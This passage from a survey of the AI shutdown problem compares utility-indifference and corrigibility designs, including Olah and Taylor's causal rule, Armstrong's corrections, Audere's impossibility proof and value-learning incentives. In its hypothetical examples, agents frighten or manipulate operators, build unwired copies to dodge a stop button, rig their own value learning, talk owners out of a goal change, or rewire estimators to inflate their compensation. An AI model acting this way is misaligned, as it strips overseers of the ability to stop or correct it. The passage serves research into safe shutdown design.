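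The rule that Olah and Taylor actually proposed, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, replaces the conditioning with a causal intervention. Their aim was general: to make an agent pursue a quantity while ignoring any influence it has through one particular route. An agent that maximised its reward signal but ignored the effect of the code that computes the signal would have no reason to rewrite that code. For the button, let *d* be the agent's plan, which may choose at random among several actions, and let *d*′ be an alternative. The score of the alternative is

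*v*_*d*(*d*′) = Σ_*b* P(*b* | *d*) × E[*U* | do(*b*), *d*′],

where *b* is the state of the button. The probabilities come from the plan the agent really follows, while the outcome comes from the alternative, with the button set from outside. A plan is stable if no alternative scores higher. Committing to press when the asteroid strikes no longer helps, because setting the button from outside leaves the chance of a strike at 99%.

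Olah and Taylor illustrate the rule with an agent that has four actions. U_N counts paperclips, and U_S rewards prompt shutdown.

| Action | What happens to the button | Score if unpressed | Score if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | stays up | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | goes down | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | people press it | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | stays up | 9 | 0 |

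No single action is stable. If the agent shuts down at once, the button stays up, and with the button up it would have scored higher by making 10 paperclips. If it makes 10 paperclips, people press the button, and with the button down it would have scored higher by shutting down. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some random mixture of actions is stable. Here the agent makes 10 paperclips half the time and shuts down the other half, so the chance of a press is one half and both actions score 5.

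The agent has no reason to press or destroy the button, which is the result Olah and Taylor wanted. But its real score is 0 whether it shuts down or makes paperclips. Half the time it shuts down although nobody asked it to, and the other half it makes the paperclips and people press the button, after which the paperclips count for nothing. By the same scoring, destroying the button would have earned it 9.

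A longer game has the same flaw. The agent has ten steps, in each of which it can make a paperclip or shut down permanently, and people press the button once it has made 8 paperclips. After a press, each step of being off scores 1. One commenter worked out that, under the stable plan, the agent keeps making paperclips until the press with probability 5/9 and otherwise shuts down at the start. The agent calculates that each option is worth 50/9, or about 5.6, but the plan's true expected score is 10/9. Taylor looked for a rule that would stop the agent from making extra paperclips after a press in such games, but could not find one that the agent would keep if it could change its own rule.

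Another commenter showed that the rule makes the agent ignore warning signs. Suppose a button goes down if a coin lands heads, and the agent sees the coin before making either a paperclip or a staple. A paperclip scores 3 if the button is down, a staple scores 2 if it is up, and anything else scores 0. The best plan is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which scores 2.5 on average. But the agent imagines somebody setting the button from outside, so it doesn't treat the coin as evidence about the button. It always makes a paperclip and averages 1.5. In the shutdown case, an agent that saw its operators growing worried would not start winding down its work, although the commenter wanted it to treat those signs as evidence that its goal was wrong. The wiki article makes a related suggestion that such an agent might give a very low probability to the real world, because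 it can't represent how the button depends on everything else.

Armstrong suggested a simpler rule in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*. The agent estimates the probability of a press from the evidence it had before acting and keeps that estimate fixed while comparing actions. Taylor replied that this probability has to be based on an assumed plan, which may not be the one the agent follows. For example, if the assumed plan is to act at random, and people would never press the button on a random agent, the real agent would be confident that no one will press it and wouldn't look at the button. Three years later, a commenter added that the rule also conditions on the state of the button, so the lottery trick works against it.

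### Translating the weights

Armstrong's next proposal lets the probability of a press change and corrects for the change afterwards. In *Translation "counterfactual"*, a press is as likely as not to begin with, and the agent takes an action that raises its probability to 3/4. Normally the agent would now pursue U_S in three cases out of four. The correction brings this back to one half by changing what the agent does in some of the cases where somebody presses:

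| Button | Goal the agent pursues | Before the action | After it, uncorrected | After it, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed | U_S | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Pressed | U_N | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Unpressed | U_N | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Suppose U_N is worth 10, U_S is worth 6, and the probability of a press is 1/2 before the action, so the agent expects 8. Without the correction, raising that probability to 3/4 would lower the expectation to 7, and reducing it to 1/4 would raise the expectation to 9, so the agent would work to prevent a press. With the correction, it expects 8 in all three cases. Unlike designs that use a failing signal or a hidden die, this one doesn't require the agent to act on false probabilities.

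The table's middle row shows the drawback of the correction, since the agent ignores one press in three after the action. If it had instead made a press less likely, it would sometimes shut down when nobody had asked it to. The correction makes the agent indifferent to the probability of a press by loosening the link between the button and the agent's goal, but that link is the reason for having a button.

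The correction also responds only to changes in the probability of a press. Suppose the operators will press the button with probability one half whatever a coin shows, and the coin is worth 10 on heads and nothing on tails under U_N. If U_S is worth 6, the agent expects 5/2 + 6/2 = 5.5. If it instead arranges for the button to be pressed exactly when the coin lands tails, the probability is still one half, so the correction does not change. But U_N now applies only after heads, and the agent expects 10/2 + 6/2 = 8. The agent can therefore still gain by influencing which outcomes lead to a press, as long as the overall probability of a press stays the same.

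*All the indifference designs* describes several variants. The default probability can stay fixed, or it can change with what the agent observes but not with what it does, which is the option Armstrong prefers. Under that option, the agent can learn that its operators intend to press the button, but it gains nothing by changing their minds. The weights can be probabilities, as in the table, or multipliers on the two utility functions. Multipliers are simpler because they can go below 0 or above 1. For example, the designers could subtract a quarter from the weight of U_S whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent would then maximise ¾U_S + ¼U_N after a press and 1¼U_N − ¼U_S without one. Armstrong mentions that such mixtures may be unusual. Here U_S has a negative weight if nobody presses the button, so the agent would gain by making things go badly by the standard of safe shutdown.

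He also lists an alternative to indifference, which is penalizing the agent for any large change in the probability of a press. This would directly discourage manipulation, but designers would have to decide how large the penalty should be.

### Events the agent can't rig

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017, revised 2018) treats the subject more precisely. A history is a full record of the agent's observations and actions. The paper defines an event X by a function that gives each complete history the probability that X happened in it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and together with a model of the world it fixes how likely X is at any point. X is unriggable if this probability is the same under every policy, whatever has happened so far. Otherwise it is riggable. For a robot that hands out wristbands at the door of a concert, a customer's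 age is unriggable, but whether the customer has a wristband is riggable.

The running example is a robot that can give somebody a wristband, refuse one, or ask for ID. Half the people who arrive are adults, and each person looks like they belong to their true age group with probability 2/3. Asking for ID loses the robot 1 point but always reveals the person's true age group. When the robot doesn't ask, a human checks the person's ID 1% of the time, corrects any mistake, and deducts 1 point from the robot for it. Later the same robot works at the bar, where it earns 1 point for serving a drink to somebody with a wristband and loses 1 point for serving somebody without one.

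If the robot cared only about the door, it would give wristbands to everyone who looked adult. A third of those people are minors, and a human catches 1% of the mistakes, so the robot would lose an average of 1/300 of a point per person. The two main policies compare as follows when the bar is also counted.

- **Wristbands for those who look adult:** half the people end up with a wristband and buy a drink. The robot expects 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300, or about 0.50 points per person.
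- **Wristbands for everybody:** a human catches a mistake in 1 case out of 200, and the robot loses a point. In the other 199 it sells a drink. It expects 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100.

The wristbands were supposed to show the robot whom to serve, but the robot controls who gets one, so it makes everybody eligible by giving them all wristbands.

#### What would have happened under a standard policy

The policy counterfactual replaces the riggable event with one that depends on what would have happened under a default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke use asking everybody for ID as the default policy and define a new event Y, which is true if the person would have had a wristband had the robot followed that policy. They prove that Y is unriggable. The robot's actions can teach it about the person, but they can't change what the default policy would have led to. In this example, Y is true exactly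 when the person is an adult. The robot doesn't have to follow the default policy, which would be a poor choice because it earns −1 per person.

The robot now earns a point for a drink if Y is true and loses one if Y is false. If it gives wristbands only to people who look adult, its expected total is 50/300. Giving them to everybody brings no extra sales, because the robot already knows that a person who looks under age probably is. The additional fines cut the total to 49/300. The robot therefore gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

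At the bar, the robot now ignores the wristband and goes by its own estimate of the person's age. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that this makes the method unsuitable when people want to use X to control the agent in the real world. If X is the press of a shutdown button, the agent would ignore exactly those presses that its own behaviour provoked. Suppose the default policy is to do nothing. People rarely press the button on a machine that does nothing, so if the agent does something alarming and they press it, the agent concludes that they would not have pressed it under the default policy and carries on with U_N.

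#### Rare events that stand in for the real one

The causal counterfactual uses two unriggable stand-in events, one for X happening and one for X not happening. A stand-in's probability can never exceed the lowest probability that any policy could give the event it stands for, so if X has certainly not happened, its stand-in is impossible. The stand-ins must also be independent of the rewards attached to them, and at least one must always remain possible. The agent gets a reward only when a stand-in occurs. Once X is certain, only its stand-in remains possible, so the agent pursues the goal attached to X.

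For the robot, the stand-ins are "a human checks this person's ID and they are an adult" and "a human checks it and they are a minor". The robot earns or loses a point for a drink only in those cases, so it serves as if somebody always checked. This is a form of effective disbelief. Sales now add 1/200 to its expected score whatever it does at the door, since a checked adult always ends up with a wristband and a checked minor never does. Giving wristbands only to those who look adult yields a total of 1/200 − 1/300 = 1/600, and giving them to everybody yields 0. The robot is therefore honest at the door again, and at the bar it serves whoever has a wristband, even if a person changed it.

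The concert example avoids the problem of people pressing the button in vain, because a spot check at the door doesn't change how anybody behaves afterwards. This is due more to the choice of example than to the method. Taylor's objection still applies when the rare event is a shutdown button that won't go down. All the figures also assume that the robot knows the true odds. If its model of the world is wrong, Armstrong and O'Rourke advise designers to define the events in terms of that model.

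### Imagining that somebody tries to press

A jammed button is strange to imagine because people want to press it and can't. The forum post *Stop button* (2021) intervenes one step earlier, on whether people try to press the button. It gives the agent one set of values for the counterfactual in which a person tries, where it gets credit for stopping, and another for the counterfactual in which nobody tries, where it gets credit for its ordinary goal. The agent therefore gets credit for being willing to stop even when nobody actually wants it to, and in neither case can its behaviour change whether somebody tries. The post suggests implementing this by simulating people who want to press the button and people who don't, and training the agent on both.

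In the discussion of *Stop button*, a critic pointed out that the agent has a strong incentive to cut the wires to the button or to build a copy of itself without wires. It can then press the button, satisfy the part of its utility function that concerns stopping, and leave the copy to pursue the ordinary goal. The author accepted that the proposal doesn't cover delegation and thought it would need a separate measure to limit the agent's overall impact.

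The same critic also objected that the agent could have a reason to frighten people to learn what they will do. During training, the simulated people either go for the button or leave it alone, whatever the agent does. The agent wants to know as early as possible which case it is in, because preparing for both lowers its utility. It can find out by doing something frightening. Real people would reach for the button, so if these people don't, something is holding them back and the agent can pursue its ordinary goal without the button being pressed. If the agent loses one unit of utility per step by preparing for both cases, and the people would otherwise take ten steps to show what they want, frightening them into showing it in one step saves nine units.

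The author answered that the agent would learn in training that its behaviour has no effect on the people, so it would have no reason to frighten them and could simply watch. The critic doubted that a capable agent would learn this. An agent with a general understanding of physics and people would expect frightened people to react, and would take their calm as a sign that somebody was interfering with the simulation. Its behaviour in training would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in the real world, where people do react. The critic's argument is convincing for an agent that reasons about its situation in this way, though neither side tested it. A later proposal, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, moves further from outcomes and rewards the agent for a causal connection between what people want and what happens.

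### What each version fixes and costs

The coin and the construction machines serve as a common test. The table shows whether the arm raises the agent's score, which software the agent writes, and what it does when somebody really presses the button.

| Version | Does the arm pay? | Software it writes | After a real press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on no press | yes | ignores the button | stops |
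| Signal that sometimes fails | no | ignores the button | stops, unless the signal fails |
| Button set from outside, fixed weights | no | obeys the button | stops, unless the mechanism holds the button up |
| Olah and Taylor's stable plan | no | obeys, unless a press is very unlikely | stops |
| Weight translation, using probabilities | yes, if the chance of a press stays the same | obeys, unless a press is very unlikely by default | sometimes carries on |
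| Policy counterfactual | no | depends on how likely a press is under the default policy | stops only if people would also have pressed under that policy |

Setting the button from outside does best on these tests, and Olah and Taylor's plan does nearly as well. Both have drawbacks that the table doesn't show. The agent overlooks warnings that the button will be pressed, and it acts as if the button were unrelated to what people want, so it is willing to take bets that it will almost certainly lose. If a hidden die implements the fixed weights, the agent also has a motive to pacify people whose button has failed.

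Armstrong ends his survey of the designs by asking which of them an agent would keep if it could press a second button to remove them. He had not worked out the answer or seen anyone else address the question. Taylor's reply to Armstrong's simpler rule gives one reason for concern. Suppose an agent puts the chance of a button press at 30% today and would raise it to 80% tomorrow if its operators looked worried. Today the agent models the button as independent of their worries, so it regards tomorrow's revision as a mistake. If it can edit itself, it will fix the estimate at 30% and ignore how worried the operators look.

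## Losing bets on whether the button will be pressed

Other people can exploit an agent that acts on false odds that its button will be pressed. Even if the agent knows the true odds, it may accept a bet it is almost certain to lose, because it doesn't use those odds when it plans.

### The deal with the businessperson

Take the design in which the shutdown signal fails one time in a hundred and the agent plans as though it failed after every press. Suppose that U_N counts dollars and the agent has $1 million. The agent offers a businessperson a deal. It will make sure that somebody presses the button, and the businessperson will get the $1 million if the signal arrives but pay the agent $10 million if it fails.

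| | Odds the agent acts on | True odds |
|---|---|---|
| Signal fails, agent has $11 million | 1 | 0.01 |
| Signal arrives, agent has nothing | 0 | 0.99 |
| Average holding with the deal | $11 million | $110,000 |
| Change from keeping the $1 million | +$10 million | −$890,000 |

The businessperson expects to gain $890,000, and would still gain on average even if the signal failed one time in twelve. When the signal arrives, the agent switches to U_S and shuts down, and its owners lose the money.

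The deal also gives the agent a reason to cause a press, an incentive the design was meant to remove. Suppose the two sides can test the wire without a press. If nobody presses, the agent uses the true odds and values the bet at −$890,000. After a press, it values the bet at +$10 million. With a 40% chance of a press, the bet's average value is about $3.5 million, so making the press certain is worth about $6.5 million more to the agent.

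A commenter on Armstrong's post *Double indifference is better indifference* described the problem more generally. The agent will bet at any odds that it will never switch goals, because it behaves like a pure U_N-maximiser, which would accept such bets.

Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, describes a similar bet for the 2015 design, which acts as though nobody will press the button. U_N counts the paperclips that exist a year from now. The agent can place a bet in a sealed container that stays shut for 364 days, so the bet can't affect whether anyone presses the button. The bet adds one paperclip if nobody has pressed the button and destroys a million if somebody has. If a press is 99% likely, the bet loses about 990,000 paperclips on average, but the agent values it at one paperclip and accepts.

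### Buying and selling across the two cases

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such bets follow from a very simple kind of reward. Let Z be an unriggable event. The agent gets a constant, *c*, if Z happens, and its ordinary reward, R, if it doesn't. Its expected reward is

P(Z) × *c* + P(not Z) × E[R | not Z].

The agent can influence only the last factor, so it makes the same choices as an agent that believes Z is impossible. If Z is a coin landing heads, the agent will bet a million dollars on tails to win a cent. It knows the coin could land heads, but it has nothing to lose if that happens.

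An uncompensated agent might bet the same way if its U_S assigns no value to money, much as a man without heirs might bet his estate on surviving the year. Designers could correct this by including the losses in U_S. That wouldn't work with the 2015 compensation term, which rises by as much as U_S falls.

We can express the agent's willingness to bet as the prices it would pay for two tickets. One pays $1 if nobody presses the button, and the other pays $1 if somebody does. Suppose the true chance of a press is 40%. The table shows the most each buyer would pay for each ticket, assuming the agent with fixed weights of 0.75 and 0.25 values money equally under both its goals.

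| Buyer | Pays $1 if nobody presses | Pays $1 if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trader | 60 cents | 40 cents |
| Agent with the 2015 compensation | $1 | nothing |
| Agent with fixed weights | 75 cents | 25 cents |

A broker can profit from these differences without risk. He sells the 2015 agent a no-press ticket for 99 cents and sells an ordinary trader a press ticket for 35 cents. He has collected $1.34 and will owe $1 whether or not the button is pressed, so he keeps 34 cents. The agent will put all its money into such tickets. If it spends $1 million, it gets about 1.01 million tickets, which will pay about $606,000 on average.

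Someone who trades only with the agent takes some risk but wins on average. An operator who is allowed to press the button can avoid that risk. For a cent, the agent would sell a claim to money that is paid if the button is pressed, and the operator could then press the button and collect. Two subagents with different views of the button could make similar contracts with each other.

### The impossibility result

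Audere's proof shows that replacing the compensation formula won't remove the problem. It concerns an agent with a utility function U that should be indifferent to some event, such as a press. Audere considers two conditions:

- *Weak indifference.* If one action has a higher expected U than another when somebody presses the button, and also when nobody does, the agent prefers it. An agent that violated this condition would accept less in both cases just to change the probability of a press.
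- *Sane pure bets.* If two actions make a press equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U.

Weak indifference is one way to state precisely that the agent must not cause or prevent a press. The condition on sane bets is one way to state precisely that it must otherwise maximise U_N. Audere shows that no agent can always meet both conditions without having circular preferences.

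The original example is a war between two countries. The agent can bet on either side, but the courier who carries the bet persuades whichever king he visits to surrender. One commenter restated it in terms of shutdown. The agent can behave in a way that alarms its operators or in a way that reassures them. It can also prepare to keep running, for instance by building factories, or prepare to stop, by doing work that people can interrupt at no cost. Audere's numbers then become:

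| Option | U if nobody presses | U if somebody presses | Chance of no press | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm people, prepare to run | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Alarm people, prepare to stop | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Reassure people, prepare to stop | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reassure people, prepare to run | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The proof compares the options in pairs:

1. If the agent alarms people, a press is 90% likely whatever it prepares for. Sane betting requires it to prefer preparing to stop, which is worth 0.8, to preparing to run, which is worth 0.1.
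2. If it prepares to stop, reassuring people is better by 0.1 whether or not anyone presses. Weak indifference requires it to prefer reassuring them.
3. If it reassures people, a press is only 10% likely. Sane betting requires it to prefer preparing to run.
4. If it prepares to run, alarming people is better by 0.1 in both cases. Weak indifference requires it to prefer alarming them, which is the option it started with.

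The agent therefore prefers each option to the one before it and the first to the last. A trader could charge it a small fee for each of the four swaps and leave it with the option it started with. Audere adds that a similar example exists for any utility function that scores at least two outcomes differently.

Designers can't avoid this problem by choosing a more intuitive definition of indifference. Under that definition, the agent is indifferent between two actions if they have the same expected U when the button is pressed and the same expected U when it isn't. Suppose action A is better than action B in both cases, and imagine an action C with A's expected U in each case but B's chance of a press. Sane betting makes the agent prefer C to B, and the new definition makes it indifferent between A and C, so it must prefer A to B, which is weak indifference again. One commenter asked how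 anyone would construct C, and the argument does require the agent to have preferences about actions that may not be available.

Another commenter suggested that the agent could toss a coin between the two options worth 0.8. This works when all four options are available, because the agent expects 0.8 whether or not anybody presses the button, and no single option beats that in both cases. But if somebody offers it the options two at a time, its preferences still form a cycle.

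### Which condition to give up

An ordinary U_N-maximiser does not satisfy weak indifference. It would rather reassure people than alarm them, preparing to run either way, although alarming them is better by 0.1 whether or not the button is pressed. It accepts a loss of 0.1 to make a press less likely, which is the behaviour that indifference is meant to prevent.

The 2015 agent bets badly because it considers only what happens if nobody presses the button. It therefore alarms people and prepares to run, which gives it an expected U of 0.1 when it could have had 0.8. The agent with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 makes the same choice, but its weights limit how bad its bets can get. It will risk at most $3 betting that the button will stay unpressed for each $1 it could win, while the 2015 agent accepts odds of a million to one.

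Some commenters questioned whether sane betting is desirable. One didn't want an AI with a shutdown button to plan how to get good results after the button was pressed. Audere replied that such an AI would bet a million dollars against a cent that nobody would press it.

Another commenter imagined an AI that uses medicine to raise human intelligence. It can run careful studies and cooperate with people, or it can release a virus that raises intelligence faster and also makes people love the AI and never want to stop it. If a press is equally unlikely either way, sane betting favours the virus. This is a strong objection to treating the condition as a safety requirement, because the condition compares actions that make a press equally likely and doesn't account for why people aren't pressing the button.

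Weak indifference has a similar flaw, since it also depends only on probabilities and averages. Suppose there is an even chance of a press, and an unrelated coin toss pays $10 on heads. The agent could rig the coin to land heads exactly when nobody presses the button, or rig the button to be pressed exactly when the coin lands tails. Both plans give the same probabilities, so the 2015 agent values them equally, but only the second tampers with the button.

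The commenter who gave the virus example suggested a form of causal indifference. This separates the two plans, because a rigged coin still follows the button but a button set from outside doesn't follow the coin. The commenter accepted that the resulting agent would be irrational in some way.

That irrationality also leads the agent to accept losing bets. The agent with the hidden die, from *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, ignores evidence that its operators will press the button. Suppose they have announced that they will press it at noon. Somebody offers the agent a bet in which it wins $10 if they press and the button stays up, and pays $5 if they press and the button goes down. If the agent gives equal weight to the two positions of the button and values money under both goals, it expects to gain $2.50, but it will almost certainly lose $5.

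Designers might instead give up the assumption that the agent always has a preference, as Thornley does. But his agents ignore how likely each shutdown time is, so they would presumably also misjudge bets on when somebody will stop them. Like Audere's proof, his theorems in the earlier paper on the shutdown problem are meant to narrow the search for designs. Audere advises designers to look for agents that violate one of the two conditions in clear, limited ways.

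### Whether designers can stop the bets

It is hard to solve this problem by forbidding the agent to gamble, because many bets don't look like gambling. In the construction example, the agent in effect stakes 1,001 units to win 0.01, at odds of about 100,000 to 1, without a contract or a counterparty. Any project that pays off only if the agent keeps running has the same structure. A ban on gambling would have to cover all such projects, or the designers would have to decide how much the agent may lose through each one if somebody stops it.

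The deciding event could instead be one the agent can't influence, such as the quantum measurement that Armstrong recommends in *Utility indifference*. But the agent could still bet on the result, and the measurement's constant, well-known odds would even make it easier for a businessperson to decide what bet to offer.

Keeping the event secret doesn't help much either. The agent that expects to gain $2.50 from the noon bet can't see the hidden die that decides how the button behaves, but it can see its operators and the button, which is enough to settle the bet. Any mechanism has to affect whether the agent stops, and people can bet on that.

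Designers could also accept the losses in exchange for safety. If the agent controls $1 million and can't borrow, a foolish bet costs at most that much, which would be a small loss if the design reliably let people stop a dangerous system. For bets that only involve money, this seems to be the best reply.

### How a bad bet can become dangerous

Even a bet with limited stakes can affect whether people use the button. If the agent has bet $1 million of its owners' money that nobody will press it, operators who suspect a fault have to weigh that loss against the risk of letting the agent continue, and may wait too long. The 2015 agent doesn't bet in order to deter them, but it has no reason to avoid deterring them. Whoever took the other side of the bet gains if somebody presses the button, and so has a reason to raise false alarms. After a few of those, the operators may stop responding to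 real ones.

Other bets risk more than money. An agent that expects to keep running may choose a faster industrial process that becomes dangerous without supervision. It treats the harm after a press as irrelevant, just as it does with the software that ignores the button. Capping its bank balance would not prevent this.

The same false odds can also lead the agent to act against people directly. The agent with the hidden die takes the noon bet because it gives so much weight to cases in which people press the button but it stays up. In those cases people may turn to bombs to stop it, which gives the agent a reason to manipulate them. It would still have that reason even if its designers refused every bet on its behalf.

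## Indifference to a change of goal

The designs so far deal only with the order to stop. People who find a fault in an agent's goal will often want to replace the goal and keep the agent running. *Corrigibility Transformation* treats shutdown as a special case of this, in which the new goal is to shut down immediately. The same compensation applies if U_S is replaced with any new utility function. But an agent that expects to learn new values may be able to influence which values it learns, a problem that the shutdown button does not raise.

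### Why a learner steers its own lessons

Armstrong's 2015 paper on motivated value selection considers agents that learn values from people while operating. Such an agent must want something from the start, or it would have no reason to do anything, including learn. Its current values then affect how it learns. It could question the people most likely to give the answer it wants, question them when they are tired, or bribe them.

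In one example, an agent doesn't know whether it ought to bake people cakes or kill them, and it thinks each is equally likely to be right. It can either bake one cake or kill three people. It can ask its programmers first, and their answer will settle which is right.

If the agent judges its later actions by its present, divided values, it won't ask. After the answer "cake" it would bake one cake, which is worth 0.5 to it now, and after "death" it would cause three deaths, which are worth 1.5. Asking is worth 1 on average, while causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5. The agent should instead judge each future by the values it will have then. That makes asking worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

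This repair fails if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmers will say "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly divided and three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it avoids asking and kills three people, even though it already knows the answer. If cakes were the easier option, it would be just as eager to ask, and would give something up to get the answer.

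Armstrong's solution, "conservation of expected ethics", requires that whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to assign to a value later equals the probability it assigns now. An agent that knows what it will learn must already believe it. This equality must also hold conditional on any fact. Otherwise, suppose the agent doesn't yet know which option will be easier, but expects to hear that the harder one is right. Asking leaves the probability that cake is right at one half, but lowers the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so the agent still avoids asking.

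Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) reproduced this behaviour in small learning agents in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. Each agent moves around a grid of twelve squares and can ask either parent whether to become a banker, which is worth 10 points, or a doctor, which is worth 1. Each step loses it 0.1 points. One agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", so it didn't ask. It kept giving the two careers equal weight and went straight for the banker's reward, which it valued at 4.9. By the doctor's reward function, it scored −0.1. A second agent, which scored itself by what the mother would have said if it had followed a fixed default policy, went straight for the doctor's reward and got 0.9.

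If the agent can affect which reward function it expects to learn, the learning process is riggable, and the agent may choose an action that earns less reward under every goal it might learn. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother loses the agent 1 point under either career. The agent still asks her, because it ends up with 9 points under "banker" instead of 1 under "doctor".

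Even an unriggable process can leave room for manipulation. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white and wants white to win, or plays as black and wants black to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals but not the pieces. Each goal is still 50% likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer a stronger condition, uninfluenceability, under which what the agent learns depends only on facts about its environment. The 2015 condition also rules out the swap, because the swap changes the probability that the agent will want white to win, given heads, from 1 to 0.

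These conditions are hard to meet. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. In 2015 Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that met his condition. He turned to compensation, which lets people change the goal as they like and adjusts the agent's reward to make up for the difference.

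### The reward paid at the switch

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider an agent that has the reward function R until a certain time and R′ afterwards. Just after the switch, it receives a single corrective reward:

C = V\*(R) − V(R′)

V\*(R) is the highest expected total, measured by R, that any policy could still achieve from that point. V(R′) is the total, measured by R′, that the agent expects from its own policy. Holtman's *f*_c has the same form.

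Suppose an agent runs a greenhouse and its goal is to produce as many kilos of tomatoes as possible. At noon, the owners will change its goal to lettuces. It has three possible plans for the morning:

| Morning plan | Tomatoes if the goal stayed the same | Lettuces after the switch | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tend the tomatoes | 100 | 30 | +70 | 100 |
| Prepare lettuce beds | 60 | 90 | −30 | 60 |
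| Talk the owners out of the switch | 95 | no switch | none | 95 |

Without the correction, the plans are worth 30, 90 and 95, so the agent talks the owners out of the switch. With the correction, it tends the tomatoes. At noon it receives 70, which nothing it does later can change. Its total will then be 100 if it grows lettuces and 70 if it carries on with the tomatoes, so it grows lettuces.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's Theorem 17 states that this always happens. Up to the switch, the agent's actions are optimal for R, and after it they are optimal for R′. To prove the first half, they add up what the agent expects before the switch:

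V(R′) + V\*(R) − V(R′) = V\*(R)

The agent maximises its corrected reward by doing whatever is best for R. C is already fixed by the time the agent pursues R′, so it doesn't affect what the agent does then. In the concert example, the same correction stops the robot from handing out wristbands in order to sell more drinks later.

Before the switch, the agent plans as if it will always have its old goal, which can be wasteful. Armstrong proves that if it can act now or wait for a larger gain, it waits, even if the switch will come first. Suppose the tomatoes would weigh 80 kilos if picked at eleven and 100 if picked at three. The agent leaves them on the vine, although it knows that by three it will no longer want to pick them. It would also ruin the lettuce beds for one extra gram of tomatoes. Armstrong accepts that indifference requires this kind of sacrifice, but concedes that it may be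 undesirable.

### Deleting or inflating the correction

Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that the correction is unstable, because deleting it would not change the agent's expected reward. They do not give the calculation, but the greenhouse example shows one way this can happen. The agent expects a reward of 100 whether it goes through the switch and receives the correction or removes both from its program and grows tomatoes all day. Any small advantage, such as freeing memory, would be enough to make it remove them.

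Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest shrinking one term slightly, so that the correction becomes V\*(R) − (1 − ε) × V(R′) for some small ε. The agent then expects V\*(R) + ε × V(R′). If ε is 0.01, tending the tomatoes and going through the switch is worth 100.3, so the agent keeps the arrangement unless removing it would gain more than 0.3. They think the agent would probably still behave as Theorem 17 describes.

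The drawback of the tweak is that the agent is no longer fully indifferent. The switch is now worth 0.3 more than no switch, so the agent would sacrifice up to 0.3 kilos of tomatoes to make sure it happens. Holtman's agent similarly lobbied a little when he cut its compensation to 90%. The size of the incentive also depends on where the designers put the zero point of R′. If they add 1,000 to every lettuce score, the agent grows lettuces exactly as before, but the switch is now worth 10.3 more than no switch. If they subtract 1,000, the agent loses 9.7 by switching and has a reason to resist. The designers therefore have to choose a scale for the new goal, which they didn't need to do with the full correction.

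The agent can also tamper with the estimates that determine the size of the correction. *Double corrigibility* and the post that replaced it, *Double indifference is better indifference*, describe an agent that rewires its estimator shortly before a switch. In the greenhouse, the agent would raise its estimate of the tomatoes from 100 to 110 and lower its estimate of the lettuces from 30 to 20. The correction would then be 90 instead of 70, and the agent's total would be 120. The agent can't distort its estimator very much, because it will need the estimator later to make plans.

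The proposed remedy is a second layer of compensation. Whenever the agent changes its estimator, it receives an adjustment that replaces the corrections it would get under the new estimator with those it would have received under the old one. The agent therefore gains nothing from distorting its estimator, but it can still adopt a better one for its other benefits. The second layer is unnecessary if the agent's later estimates are unbiased when judged by its earlier ones. This condition is similar to the requirement that the cake-or-death agent must not expect its values to drift in a particular direction.

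### Many changes and several agents

Owners may get the replacement goal wrong too, so the correction can be applied at every change. Suppose the greenhouse owners switch from lettuces to flowers at three o'clock, when the agent could still expect 30 from lettuces but expects only 12 from flowers. It receives a correction of 18 on top of the earlier 70, so its expected total is 12 + 70 + 18 = 100. At each point, the agent expects the same total as it would if its goal never changed again.

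With several agents, compensating each one for its own changes isn't enough. *Indifference* (Armstrong 2019), developed with Henrik Åslund, describes two self-driving cars training for a race. The training track sometimes ices over, but the real one won't. When a car skids, its controllers brake it remotely and compensate it so that it doesn't learn to avoid ice. Each car is indifferent to being braked but wins if the other is braked, so each learns to force its rival onto the ice.

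To fix this, Armstrong adds a correction to every agent's reward whenever any agent's reward function changes. Suppose the second car has a 40% chance of winning and can guarantee a win by forcing the first onto the ice. The first car's expected reward would fall from 0.6 to 0, so it receives 0.6. The second car's would rise from 0.4 to 1, so it loses 0.6. Neither car gains overall, so neither has a reason to cause the skid. Armstrong proves, by working backwards from the last time step, that each agent follows the policy that is best for the current reward functions, as though none of them would ever change.

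The proof needs a definition of optimal play among several agents, which Armstrong leaves open. In the comments, David Manheim called the construction a step in the right direction. But he objected that designers would have to know a great deal about every agent to calculate the corrections, and that an agent that joined later could upset the balance. Because the construction works only for the agents it covers, a third car from another company would still gain by pushing the other two onto the ice, and no single designer controls every car on a public road.

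### Judging plans by the present goal

An agent can also be made indifferent to a change of goal without any compensating reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse agents that score every imagined future with their current reward function. They call this current-reward-function optimisation and trace the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code.

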